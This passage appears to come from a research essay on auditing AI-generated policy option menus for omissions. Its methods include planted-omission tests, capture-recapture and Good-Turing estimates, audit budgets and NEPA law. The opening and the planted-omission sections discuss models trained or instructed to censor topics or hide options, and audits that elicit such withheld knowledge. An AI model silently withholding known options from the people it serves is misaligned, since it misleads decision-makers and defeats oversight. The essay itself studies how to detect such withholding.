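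In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that developers had already trained to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, so they did not need to plant anything. These models may be more realistic, since the researchers warn that planted behaviours can be unlike natural ones and easier to detect. For 90 questions, they counted how many of over 1,500 known facts each model mentioned across ten answers. Some techniques brought out more facts, notably having the model continue a plain text instead of replying in a chat, but none eliminated false answers. The list of facts came from another AI model's answers, so it was closer to a rival set than to a frame, and anything that model left out could not count as an omission.

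Two other studies come closer to the flood problem by deleting known items from finished work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed one fact at a time from notes of medical consultations, then gave AI judges the note and the consultation transcript. With eight simple judge designs, the judges scored the incomplete note below the intact one in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added or altered a fact instead, the judges scored the changed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs.

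The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the intact ones. Another flagged 24.6% and 2.7%. The procedure resembles comparing a menu with an independently generated list, so these results suggest that listing options first works better than reading the menu and asking what is missing. But the judges had a transcript that contained the missing fact, and a flood auditor has no equivalent source.

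*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed lists of correct answers. The models noticed planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on intact lists, detection was about 30% for wrong entries and 9% for omissions, and the 9% could be due to chance. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tested whether models notice text deleted from a document, found that the task becomes harder when less is missing. A menu that lacks one important option may therefore be especially hard to check by reading it.

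### How to plant missing options

None of these exercises suppresses options in a menu and then looks for them with independent lists, but the experiment would be fairly simple. The tester chooses 20 past decisions and asks a model about each one 30 times. For each decision, the tester picks two valuable options that the model names in nearly every answer, for a total of 40. The tester then instructs or trains one copy of the model to leave these options out, and keeps an intact copy for comparison. Auditors check menus from both copies without knowing which is which or how many options are missing.

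The tester first has to check that the options are gone. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A model told never to mention buyouts might still propose "voluntary property acquisition", so the tester should ask the altered copy many times in different words and have a person read the answers.

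Suppose the rivals list 34 of the 40 planted omissions, the matching correctly shows 31 of those as missing from the menu, and 28 of those pass the feasibility screening. The audit has recovered 70% of the omissions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 82%. Of the 12 it missed, six were never listed, three were lost in matching and three were screened out. The auditor can use these counts to decide whether to recruit more rivals, improve the matching or relax the screening. If the audit also reports two of the same 40 options as missing from the intact copy, which includes them all, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

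The tester also needs a rule for menus that indicate they are incomplete. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a benchmark for answers that drop critical information, counts a silent omission only when two AI judges agree that an item is missing and neither sees any sign in the answer that something was left out. A flood menu that ends with a note that changes in land use are also possible still omits buyouts, but the note gives the council a reason to ask about those changes.

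How the tester suppresses the options can also matter. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained with the method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% for those trained with the hardest. This should make little difference to a comparison of lists, because the rivals never question the altered model. It could matter a lot for tests of whether a system knows an option and is holding it back. Testing an adversarial searcher doesn't require an altered model, because the tester can delete a good option from the written menu.

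The main weakness is that the tester can suppress only options that the model would otherwise have named. Other models probably name many of those too, so the measured recovery rate will be too high for options like replacing the low bridge, which only the engineers listed. To test for such options, the tester could give the bridge's maintenance records to the altered model but not to the other models, confirm that the altered model now proposes replacing the bridge, and then suppress that option. The tester should report the recovery rates for common and obscure options separately, because an average would depend on how many of each the tester chose to suppress.

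### From restaurants to policy options

Recovery rates may not carry over from a test to real decisions, even when the task stays the same. Fox and colleagues ran their judges on 261 notes from commercial products and found that the thresholds they had set on the planted omissions no longer worked. After they adjusted the threshold, the single prompt that lists facts first still found more omissions than the best simple judge and raised half as many false alarms. A test with planted omissions may therefore be better for choosing an audit method than for predicting how many omissions the method will find.

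Moving from a closed list to an open one creates a further problem, because step-by-step reasoning may help less. Chen and colleagues showed models 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for every word that fitted. The largest model in their main comparison scored 0.48 on a scale that combines precision and recall, but 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time. With step-by-step reasoning, this kind of gap almost disappeared for GPT-5.1. But when models had to write tests that would accept every correct version of a computer program, reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 and only partly helped Anthropic's Opus. As with good flood measures, no short rule defines all the correct programs.

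Policy options also differ from restaurants because people can create them while writing the list. A restaurant has a name and an address before anyone asks for a recommendation, but an engineer can combine two flood measures into a third or design one that no city has tried. The total number of options also depends on the matching rule.

Parts of a policy decision can still have a full list of options. If a government grant pays only for measures on a published list, that list is the frame for what the grant could fund. If the council wants to know which of its pumping stations to upgrade, the frame is the city's inventory. The auditor can report true coverage for those questions, as long as they don't apply the same percentage to the wider question of how to reduce flood damage.

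## Can we estimate the options that nobody listed?

The flood audit's three lists name 18 options between them, and the council would like to know how many more there are. The more the lists overlap, the fewer options probably remain unlisted. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations, with methods known as capture-recapture. The arithmetic is easy, but the results depend on assumptions about the lists that are hard to defend for policy options.

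### Two lists and their overlap

A biologist catches some fish, tags them and puts them back, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, give the formula that follows. If the catches contain n₁ and n₂ fish, m fish are in both, and the lake holds N, then n₁/N should be close to m/n₂. Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

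N̂ = n₁n₂/m

The audited menu (M) has 8 options, and the rival AI model's list (A) has 10, including 6 of those 8. Since A contains 75% of M's options, it may also contain 75% of all options, which would make the total 10/0.75, or about 13.3. The engineers' list (P) has 12 options but only 4 of M's 8, so the same reasoning gives a total of 12/0.5, or 24. The first estimate is too low, because the three lists already contain 18 different options.

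The formula fails when the lists share nothing, because it then divides by zero, and it is biased when the lists are short. Chapman's correction reduces both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

It gives 13.1 for M and A and 22.4 for M and P. The correction is small, so it can't rescue the first estimate.

Short lists also leave a wide margin of error. Berenberg and Bagrow used a newer formula, which assumes that each source tried to find as many items as possible. For M and P, it gives a total of about 27 with a standard deviation of about 10. Even if every assumption held, we could hardly tell from these two lists whether the total was 20 or 35.

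### When the lists are not independent

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate requires that being on one list makes an option neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Suppose the two sources list shares p₁ and p₂ of the N options. Independent lists would share about Np₁p₂ of them. If the real overlap is (1 + d) times as large, the estimate tends towards

(Np₁ × Np₂)/(N(1 + d)p₁p₂) = N/(1 + d)

Positive dependence, where d is above zero, therefore makes the estimated total too small. If the city had 24 options, independent lists as long as M and A would share about 3.3. M and A share 6, which is 1.8 times as many, so the estimate is 24/1.8, or about 13.3.

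Dependence between the lists is a likely reason for the low figure, given the evidence that AI models resemble one another, but chance could also have contributed. If there were 18 options in all, two independent lists of 8 and 10 would share at least six about 16% of the time. With 24 options, that would fall to about 3%.

Sources can depend on each other in this sense without any contact, because some options are more obvious than others. Suppose there are 20 options, and each source lists each of the ten obvious ones with probability 0.8 and each of the ten obscure ones with probability 0.2. On average, each list has 10 options and two lists share 6.8, so the estimate is 10 × 10 / 6.8, or about 15, which is five too few. The missing options are mostly obscure ones.

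Estimating the obvious and obscure options separately can remove this error. In the example, each list contains 8 obvious options and 2 obscure ones. Two lists share an average of 6.4 obvious options and 0.4 obscure ones, so the estimates are 8 × 8/6.4 = 10 and 2 × 2/0.4 = 10, which add up to the correct total of 20. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea for human populations, where two lists may be independent only among people with similar characteristics. However, the auditor would have to know which options are obscure, and with an average overlap of 0.4, most pairs of lists would share no obscure options.

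Dependence between lists can also make the estimate too high. If engineers concentrate on construction and an ecologist on wetlands, their lists will overlap less than independent lists would. So we can't rely on the estimate of 24 from M and P just because it exceeds 18. Both sources probably favour obvious options, which lowers the estimate, but the engineers also know local facts that the AI system lacks, which could raise it.

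### When the matching is wrong

Matching errors change the estimate because m is the number of matches. If the auditor misses two of the six matches between M and A, the estimate rises from 13.3 to 80/4, or 20. This second error partly hides the first, because 20 exceeds 18 and so looks more believable than 13.3. If the auditor instead wrongly matches two pairs of different options, m rises to 8 and the estimate falls to 10.

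Reasonable people can also disagree about what counts as a match. The coarser rule tried earlier shortens the pooled list by only two options, from 18 to 16. But the engineers' list shrinks to 11 options and shares five with M, so the estimated total falls from 24 to 88/5, or 17.6. The estimated number of options that nobody listed therefore falls from six to fewer than two.

Berenberg and Bagrow faced the same problem on a much larger scale. They combined three collections of statements about causes, such as "virus causes sickness", and treated two phrases as the same cause or effect if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.95. They estimated from the overlap that people recognise about 293,000 causes and effects, of which the collections contained about 5.8%. They also estimated that there are about 10.2 million links between causes and effects, of which the collections contained 0.198%,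 give or take 0.174 percentage points.

Both totals are probably too high. A strict threshold would miss some phrases that mean the same thing, and each missed match raises the estimate. Wikidata also seems to contain many names of chemicals and events, so it may cover a different part of the subject from the other two collections.

### Options that appear once or twice

With three or more lists, the auditor can also use the number of lists each option appears on. In the flood audit, nine options appear on one list, six on two and three on all three. Finding many options on only one list suggests that all the lists missed others.

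Anne Chao turned this into a lower bound in 1987, which Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, review along with the methods that grew from it. For three lists, suppose each list includes a given option with probability p, independently of the others. The option appears on no list with probability (1 − p)³, on exactly one with probability 3p(1 − p)², and on exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). Multiplying out shows that

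(1 − p)³ × p²(1 − p) = [p(1 − p)²]²

If p is the same for every option, the expected number on no list, f₀, therefore follows from the numbers on one list and two lists, f₁ and f₂:

f₀ = f₁²/(3f₂) = 81/18 = 4.5

This gives a total of 22.5. For k lists, the formula is f₀ = ((k − 1)/k) × f₁²/(2f₂). If p varies between options, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unlisted options is at least this large. A mix of obvious and obscure options therefore doesn't invalidate the lower bound, but it can make the bound much smaller than the true number.

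The bound still assumes that all three lists have the same chance of naming any given option. This is doubtful in the flood audit, where six of the nine options that appear once come from the engineers. The bound also holds only on average, so a single set of lists can put the estimate above the true total by chance. If the auditor fails to match one option that is on two lists, they count it as two options that are each on one list, and the estimate rises from 22.5 to about 27.

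A related method, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the probability that the next mention will be of an option not yet listed, rather than the number of missing options. The three lists contain 30 mentions, and nine options are mentioned only once, so the estimate is 9/30, or 30%.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, show why this works. If we set aside one of the 30 mentions, its option is new relative to the other 29 exactly when it appears only once. This is true of 9 mentions, so the average over all 30 is 9/30. They prove that the average squared error is at most 5/(n − 2) for n independent mentions, even if the number of options is infinite. They also cite an older, tighter bound of 1/n, which means a typical error of up to about 18 percentage points for 30 mentions and about three for 1,000.

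The share of future mentions that will go to missing options is easier to estimate than the number of missing options, because the share depends mostly on how often the known options recur. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, prove this dependence for averages over many samples: the influence of everything else shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. They also used a search algorithm to find estimators for particular samples. When a sample had at least as many observations as there were kinds of item, the new estimators beat Good-Turing in over 96% of runs, with about 80% of Good-Turing's average squared error. But the share doesn't determine the number of missing options, since 30% of future mentions could all go to one missing option or be divided among hundreds.

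All of these proofs require independent draws from one fixed distribution. The flood lists don't meet that condition, because a list never names the same option twice and the chance that the next mention is new depends on who makes it. The engineers' list, for example, had much higher novelty than the rival AI's. The Good-Turing estimate is better suited to one model that names a single option in each of many fresh sessions.

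Predicting what a much larger sample would find is less reliable still. The Good-Toulmin formula extends the same idea to a further t times as many mentions, with tf₁ − t²f₂ + t³f₃ new options expected when no option has appeared more than three times. For the flood lists:

| Additional mentions | Calculation | New options predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 − 6 + 3 | 6 |
| 60 | 18 − 24 + 24 | 18 |
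| 90 | 27 − 54 + 81 | 54 |

The last prediction, that 90 more mentions of flood measures would include 54 that nobody has named yet, is implausible. Chatterjee and colleagues explain that small changes in the counts can change the prediction greatly when the extra sample is at least as large as the original. Predictions for samples this large therefore need further assumptions to keep them stable.

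### Counting ideas and what models know

Several researchers have used these methods on things that resemble policy options. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied five collections totaling 1,368 ideas for innovations. People who work separately sometimes propose the same idea, and more repetition suggests that there are fewer unique ideas to find. Kornish and Ulrich used the amount of repetition to estimate that there were about 1,000 unique ideas for the most narrowly defined subject and more than 2,000 for the broader ones.

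They also found that ideas with many similar neighbours tended to be more valuable, and that the least similar ideas were not generally the best. If the same is true of flood measures, the options missing from every list may be worth less on average than the listed ones. But this is only a tendency, and one excellent unlisted option would be enough to change the council's decision.

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, applied the same method to GPT-4. They asked it for products that would cost college students less than $50, collected about 1,200 ideas per session, and treated two ideas as identical if their embeddings had a similarity of 0.8 or more. They estimated that the basic prompt could produce about 3,700 unique ideas. A prompt that told the model to list short ideas first and then make them bolder and more different raised the estimate to 4,700.

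Rewriting the prompt raised the estimate by 1,000 but didn't change how many student products are possible. Meincke and colleagues say they estimated only how many ideas a particular technique could find. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the model could see its earlier ideas while it wrote new ones. A model that avoids repeating itself produces fewer duplicates than independent draws would, which makes the supply of ideas look larger than it is.

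In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) estimated how many mathematical theorems and human diseases nine language models could name. They asked for 20 theorems at a time, 30,000 times, and checked the names against reference websites. They then used a smoothed version of the Good-Toulmin formula to predict how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers. Smoothing gives less weight to the terms that made the flood predictions so extreme.

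The predictions changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). Li and colleagues summarise their experiments as showing that models output only 20% to 50% of their knowledge, but their results vary more than that. For theorems, seven of the nine models named more than half of their estimated total, while for diseases the share ranged from 23% to 100%.

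The flood auditor could use this method to estimate how many more options the audited system would name if someone kept asking. The estimate would be less reliable than for theorems, because Li and colleagues could count two names as one theorem when both led to the same web page, and no such reference exists for flood measures. The hundredfold extrapolation is also very long, and nobody checked it by collecting the extra answers.

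An auditor will usually have far fewer answers than that. McCabe and colleagues worked with ten answers per question and wanted to know how many different meanings a model might express. One simple method divides the number of options seen by the estimated share of mentions that go to those options. For the flood lists, this gives 18/0.7, or about 26. The result tends to be too low because the method treats 70% of the mentions as 70% of the options, while the missing options are usually the rare ones.

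The method also fails when every answer is different, because it divides by zero, and when every answer has appeared at least twice, because it then estimates that nothing is missing. McCabe and colleagues made a second estimate from how similar the answers are in meaning, and used it whenever it was higher or every answer was different. Using the result to correct for unseen meanings gave the most accurate measure of a model's uncertainty in all 20 combinations of model and question set. They couldn't check the estimated number of meanings directly, because nobody knows the true number.

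### Why the same lists fit different totals

More lists let the auditor relax the assumption of independence but not drop it. M and A seem to tend to agree, and the auditor can measure how strongly by using the 12 options on the engineers' list. Three of these are on both M and A, one is on M only, two are on A only and six are on neither. The odds ratio is (3 × 6)/(1 × 2) = 9, whereas a ratio of 1 would mean that the lists are independent.

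Among options not on the engineers' list, three are on both M and A, one is on M only and two are on A only. Let x be the number on none of the three lists, which is what the auditor wants to know. The odds ratio is 3x/(1 × 2), or 1.5x. If M and A agree equally strongly whether or not the engineers listed an option, then 1.5x = 9 and x = 6. The city would then have 24 options in all.

Statisticians call this the assumption of no three-way interaction. It allows any two lists to depend on each other but requires that dependence to be equally strong inside and outside the third list. This assumption could easily be wrong. If the odds ratio among the engineers' options is half what it is among the others, x is 12, and if it is twice as large, x is 3.

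| Assumption about the lists | Options nobody listed | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each list is equally likely to include any option | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| M and P are independent | 6 | 24 |
| No three-way interaction | 6 | 24 |
| Interaction ratio of 0.5 | 12 | 30 |
| Interaction ratio of 2 | 3 | 21 |

The data can't show which ratio is right. The model reproduces all the observed counts exactly with any of the three ratios, because the ratio affects only the unobserved cell. The two rows that both give 24 shouldn't reassure the council, because they come from the same 18 options and aren't separate measurements.

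Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this problem is general. Every estimate needs an untestable assumption connecting what people observed with what they didn't, so models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. More data of the same kind reduces the random error but doesn't settle which assumption to use. Adding lists doesn't remove the problem either. With four lists, the corresponding assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and its plausibility is hard to judge. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) confirms that the assumption puts no restriction on the observed data, so no pattern in the lists could contradict it.

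The choice of assumption can change the estimate substantially. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues re-analysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together named 4,400 people. They estimated 16,941 deaths (95% confidence interval 5,304 to 28,579) when they assumed no interaction among all four lists, and 9,691 (8,074 to 11,308) when they assumed instead that two of the lists were independent.

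They preferred the second assumption for reasons outside the data. Two organisations had compiled those lists from separate interviews with refugees, covering similar areas, and neither had tried to include or avoid the other's witnesses. The researchers then tested how much the estimate depended on this assumption. If the odds of being on one list were 30% lower for people missing from the other, the estimate rose from 9,691 to 12,942.

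They advise publishing no estimate when no assumption can be justified for the data at hand. In the flood audit, the auditor would report the overlaps and leave the total blank. If the council insists on a number, giving a range of 3 to 12 unlisted options is more honest than giving 6, as long as the auditor explains that the limits come from two chosen ratios and are not a confidence interval. The auditor should also say whether the ratio is probably above or below one. If the AI systems agree especially strongly on options that no engineer would think to list, the ratio is below one and more than 6 options are missing.

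### Options that nobody has thought of

Unlike the number of fish in a lake, the number of flood options depends on who is counting, because people can invent, combine and split options. The 18 measures alone make 262,143 packages, counting single measures as packages, and a buyout programme can be one option or a separate option for every street. Even a careful audit can therefore estimate only how many options of a stated kind its sources might have named.

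These methods also miss very rare options. Suppose that, besides the options the estimates cover, there are 1,000 others, each with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing on any given list. Three lists would include none of them about 74% of the time. The auditor would then see the same lists as if those options didn't exist, and the estimate would be too low by 1,000. The methods also can't detect an option that no source would ever name, because it can't affect the overlap between lists.

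Philosophers of science have debated a similar problem. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they considered. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have often failed to meet this condition. Darwin, for example, thought that particles from all over a parent's body passed into its offspring and produced similar features there. According to Stanford, Darwin never thought of the idea that parent and child are alike because both developed from the same inherited material.

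One reply is that scientific communities are now much larger than in Darwin's day and search more thoroughly, so the failures of a few individuals may be weak evidence about the present. Stanford later answered that professional science, with peer review and competition for grants, may have become more conservative. The lesson for an audit is that the number of searchers matters less than whether they look in different places.

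Failing to find an alternative can be evidence that none exists. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a long and unsuccessful search for rivals to a theory raises the probability that the theory is right, at least slightly. The search may have failed because few rivals exist, which would make the theory more likely to be right. But it may also have failed because the problem is hard, and the proof doesn't show how much weight to give each explanation.

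The size of the effect depends heavily on that second explanation. Suppose the council starts 50% confident that no option is better than its own. If searchers would find a better option 80% of the time when one exists, their failure to find one raises the council's confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%. If they would find it only 10% of the time, the council's confidence rises only to 53%.

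A test with planted omissions can estimate how often an audit finds missing options. At the invented test's recovery rate of 70%, an audit that found nothing would raise the council's confidence that no option was missing from 50% to 77%. The increase would be smaller for obscure options, such as replacing the low bridge, because an audit is less likely to find them.

### What sampling can guarantee without a full list

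Some guarantees hold even when nobody can list or count the options, because they rely on a source that produces options at random, such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, instead of a full list. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies how many options someone has to draw from such a source to find one that a whole population could accept.

Their standard of acceptability gives each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share g of the population can block an option if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 1 − g + ε of what the source produces, where ε is a small tolerance. The riverside households are 10% of the flooding city. With ε at 5%, they could block the levee only if the alternatives they all prefer make up more than 95% of the draws. A group with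 60% of the households would need more than 45%.

Chooi and colleagues prove that, for any population and any source, the options nobody can block account for at least ε of the source's output. There is therefore no need to assume that acceptable options are common. As with repeated answers, the probability that m draws all miss these options is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. This means ln(1/δ)/ε draws contain an acceptable option with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε and δ both at 5%, that is 60 draws.

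Finding out which of the 60 is acceptable is harder. Suppose a source produces only two options, one slightly more often than the other, and the population is evenly split between them. The option a group can block then depends on which is more common. Detecting a small difference ε in frequency takes on the order of 1/ε² draws, and no method can do better in the worst case.

Chooi and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this limit. It draws a large set of options, then repeatedly picks a random member of the population and removes that person's least favourite option until one remains. At the same 5% settings, their formula requires about 48,000 draws, more than any council could manage.

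Real cases may be much easier than the worst case. In one experiment, GPT-5-mini simulated 100 voters with different backgrounds, wrote a political statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each voter's point of view. A similar removal method was given only 20 voters and 20 statements. On all six topics, the average tolerance needed to make the statement it chose unblockable was below 0.002. However, the model may have given the simulated voters more orderly preferences than real people have.

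These guarantees don't ensure that we find the best option, which may not exist. Chooi and colleagues give an example in which a source produces option 1 half the time, option 2 a quarter of the time, option 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever, and everyone prefers higher-numbered options. Every option then has a better one, so with no tolerance, the population can block every option.

The guarantees also apply only to the chosen source. If a model's prompt never leads it to propose buyouts, the method ignores buyouts when deciding what a group can block. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that people affected by the decision should find the source broadly acceptable. They also found that a model can do badly when it has little information about those people. When GPT wrote a statement on abortion from the topic alone, the tolerance needed averaged 0.01 for a mixed group of simulated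 voters and 0.28 for a conservative group.

An auditor can widen the source by adding people to it. Suppose that one draw in ten comes from a randomly chosen local engineer, who has a 20% chance of proposing to replace the low bridge, and that the AI models never propose it. The proposal would then be expected in 2% of all draws. About 150 draws, some 15 of them from engineers, would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

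## What does an audit cost, and when should it stop?

The cost of an audit is mostly people's time. Model calls are cheap, but people have to write lists, check the matches, screen the candidates and review the result. If an auditor collects 150 flood proposals, 135 from an AI model and 15 from local engineers, nearly all of the cost of collecting them will be the engineers' time.

Matching grows faster than the other tasks as entries are added. The three flood lists have 30 entries, which make 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 possible pairs. Of these, 296 are between entries on different lists and 139 are between entries on the same list, which the auditor checks for duplicates. A fourth list of ten would add 345 pairs. Quadrupling the entries to 120 would give 7,140 pairs, more than 16 times as many. At 15 seconds a pair, one person would need just under two hours for the 435 pairs and about 30 hours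 for the 7,140. An AI judge can make these comparisons, but people still have to check its decisions.

### A budget for one decision

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's price page *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for the company's most capable model. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor that compares token prices, lists the smaller GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10.

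The low case below uses Sol's prices. The auditor asks the audited system thirty more times, gets one rival AI list and recruits three engineers, who write their lists separately and then merge them. The high case uses Astra's prices, with 200 repeated answers, four rival models and eight panel members whose lists stay separate, for 120 entries in all. The hours and token counts are assumptions:

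- Each answer uses 1,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output in the low case, and 10,000 of each in the high case.
- Each comparison of two entries uses 500 tokens of input, with 200 of output in the low case and 500 in the high case.
- Searching a repeated answer for the candidate exclusions uses 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output in the low case, and 5,000 and 2,000 in the high case.

| Part of the audit | Low: model calls | Low: people | High: model calls | High: people |
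|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating AI answers | $0.99 | – | $122.40 | – |
| Panel's lists | – | 4.5 hours | – | 32 hours |
| Matching | $1.73 | 3 hours | $244.20 | 20 hours |
| Screening | – | 2 hours | – | 24 hours |
| Setting the rules and reviewing the result | – | 4.5 hours | – | 24 hours |
| Total | $2.72 | 14 hours | $366.60 | 100 hours |

The table gives people's time in hours because fees vary so much by profession and place. The people cost more than the model calls if their time is worth more than $0.19 an hour in the low case or $3.67 in the high case. The table leaves out OpenAI's charges for each use of a tool such as web search. Ten searches for every answer, at ten cents each, would raise the high-case figure only to $5.71 an hour.

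At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, the low case costs about $1,400 and the high case about $10,400. The model calls in the high case cost less than $400, so the estimates would have to be very wrong for model calls to cost more than people's time.

Making fewer model calls is therefore rarely worth much. If the judge compared each entry only with its five nearest neighbours, as Zhong and colleagues did in *IdeaTaste*, it would make at most 600 comparisons instead of 7,140 and save about $196. A few missed matches could easily cost more, because each can create a false omission that an engineer has to screen.

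Using unpaid residents would reduce the cost of the audit but not the hours of work it takes. It might also leave out people who can't spare an evening, including some of those with the most to lose in a flood.

### What limited budgets left out of two audits

Research audits often cover many systems and questions, so they need many model calls, and people check only a sample of the outputs. Two of these audits describe how cost limited what they could test.

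In the Bali restaurant audit, Pitenin set the number of repetitions by budget. He sent each of the 96 queries to Perplexity ten times, to ChatGPT and Gemini five times each, and to Claude three times. Each request had six wordings, so Perplexity answered it 60 times and Claude 18 times. If an assistant names a café in one answer in twenty, the café has a 40% chance of never appearing in 18 answers and a 5% chance in 60. Spending less on one assistant can therefore make it seem to omit more options.

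Pitenin also limited Claude to two web searches per answer to save money, and 97.6% of its answers used both. Claude's repeated answers overlapped less than any other assistant's, but the search limit and the small number of repeats make that hard to interpret. When he repeated the main analysis without Claude, the conclusions about which characteristics help a venue get recommended held, but that doesn't show what Claude would have found with more searches.

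In the mental health audit, Flathers and colleagues had all 41 models answer freely but only 29 rate the lists of treatments, because rating up to 139 medications at a time requires much longer outputs. The audit still made 54,891 model calls. It can show which treatments the other twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, left out, but not how those models would have rated them. An auditor with a limited budget might do better to test fewer systems and run every test on each.

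Flathers and colleagues compared four candidates for the AI judge on accuracy and estimated cost, and chose GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate. But Luna was also one of the 41 models in the audit, so some of the answers it extracted treatments from were its own.

Eight members of the research team checked the judge's work. Each coded 75 answers, and two people coded each answer, so they covered 300 of the 35,055 answers, or less than 1%. Agreement on the first 100 fell short of the standard they had set in advance, so they clarified the instructions in three places, went back over those answers and then coded the other 200. An auditor should allow time for a round of revision like this, because people often discover that a rule is unclear only when they apply it.

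To limit the coders' workload, the sample excluded answers with more than 9,000 characters or more than 35 extracted items. The check therefore provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy on the longest answers, where it may be easiest to miss something.

### When another list is worth its cost

The auditor should get another list as long as its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

n × q × V > C

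Here n is the number of new options the auditor expects on the next list, q is the chance that a given new option changes the decision, V is the average gain if it does, and C is the cost of getting, matching and screening the list. The product nqV slightly overstates the benefit when several new options could each change the decision, because the council may adopt only one.

The Good-Turing share gives a rough value for n. In the flood audit the share is 30%, so another list of ten options should contain about three new ones. Suppose each new option has a 1% chance of changing the decision, and a change is worth $15 million, the gap between buyouts and the levee in the invented values. The next list is then worth 3 × 0.01 × $15 million = $450,000, which is far more than the whole audit costs even in the high case.

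Later options are more likely to be impractical or minor, so the auditor should lower q if few of the new options on recent lists passed screening or came close to the best option in value. If q never fell, the rule would keep this audit going almost indefinitely. A new option would always be worth $150,000, so a $3,000 list would pay for itself even if the auditor expected only one new option in fifty lists.

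Delay can also cost much more than the audit. If the levee's $25 million of benefits came evenly over ten years, each month's delay would cost about $208,000. A list that took a month would still be worthwhile if it was expected to add three options, but not if it was expected to add only one. The auditor can reduce this cost by collecting the lists at the same time.

Positive dependence between lists makes the rule stop the audit too early, because similar lists produce few new options. Suppose the council is deciding how to stop one underpass from flooding, and a better option would be worth $50,000 more to it on average. Assume each new option has a 1% chance of changing the decision, an engineers' list costs $1,000 including matching and screening, and the lists overlap exactly as they do in the main flood audit.

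With only the audited menu and one rival AI list, six of the 18 entries appear only once, so the auditor expects a third of the next entries to be new. The engineers' list of twelve should therefore add four new options, worth 4 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $2,000, which justifies its cost.

But the auditor first tries a second AI rival, which costs only a few cents and names the same ten options as the first. Now only two of the 28 entries appear once, so the auditor expects fewer than one new option on a list of twelve. The expected value of that list falls to $429, so under the rule the auditor should stop. The engineers would have added six options, worth $3,000 by the same calculation. The second AI list lowered the estimate but gave no information about what engineers know.

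This is an extreme case, but AI lists that partly repeat each other will have the same effect to a lesser degree. If the auditor counts the two identical AI lists as one, the estimate returns to $2,000. It also seems sensible to estimate n separately for each kind of source, and not to stop until at least one list has come from a different kind of source. For a decision like the flood plan, that source would be people who know the city.

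### How the law limits the search for alternatives

Governments already require some decision-makers to consider alternatives, and the US Congress has had to limit that duty. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), federal agencies must prepare a detailed statement for major actions that significantly affect the environment. Until June 2023, the Act required the statement to cover "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress then narrowed this to "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal (42 U.S.C. § 4332). The agency must also analyse any environmental harm from taking no action.

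An agency can therefore comply without listing every possible option. The duty applies to federal agencies, so it would not by itself require a city council to audit an AI system's list of options.

The US Supreme Court made it harder to challenge an agency's choices in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025. The dispute was about a railway's environmental effects, not missing alternatives, but the passage quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision* also mentions how agencies assess "feasible alternatives". Courts should defer to such judgments if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

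Lower courts have followed this closely. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026), a review by a law firm that advises companies seeking permits, found that courts consistently deferred to agencies on the range of alternatives. Agencies won over 80% of the cases it examined. When an agency loses, courts have tended to leave its decision in force while it corrects the analysis.

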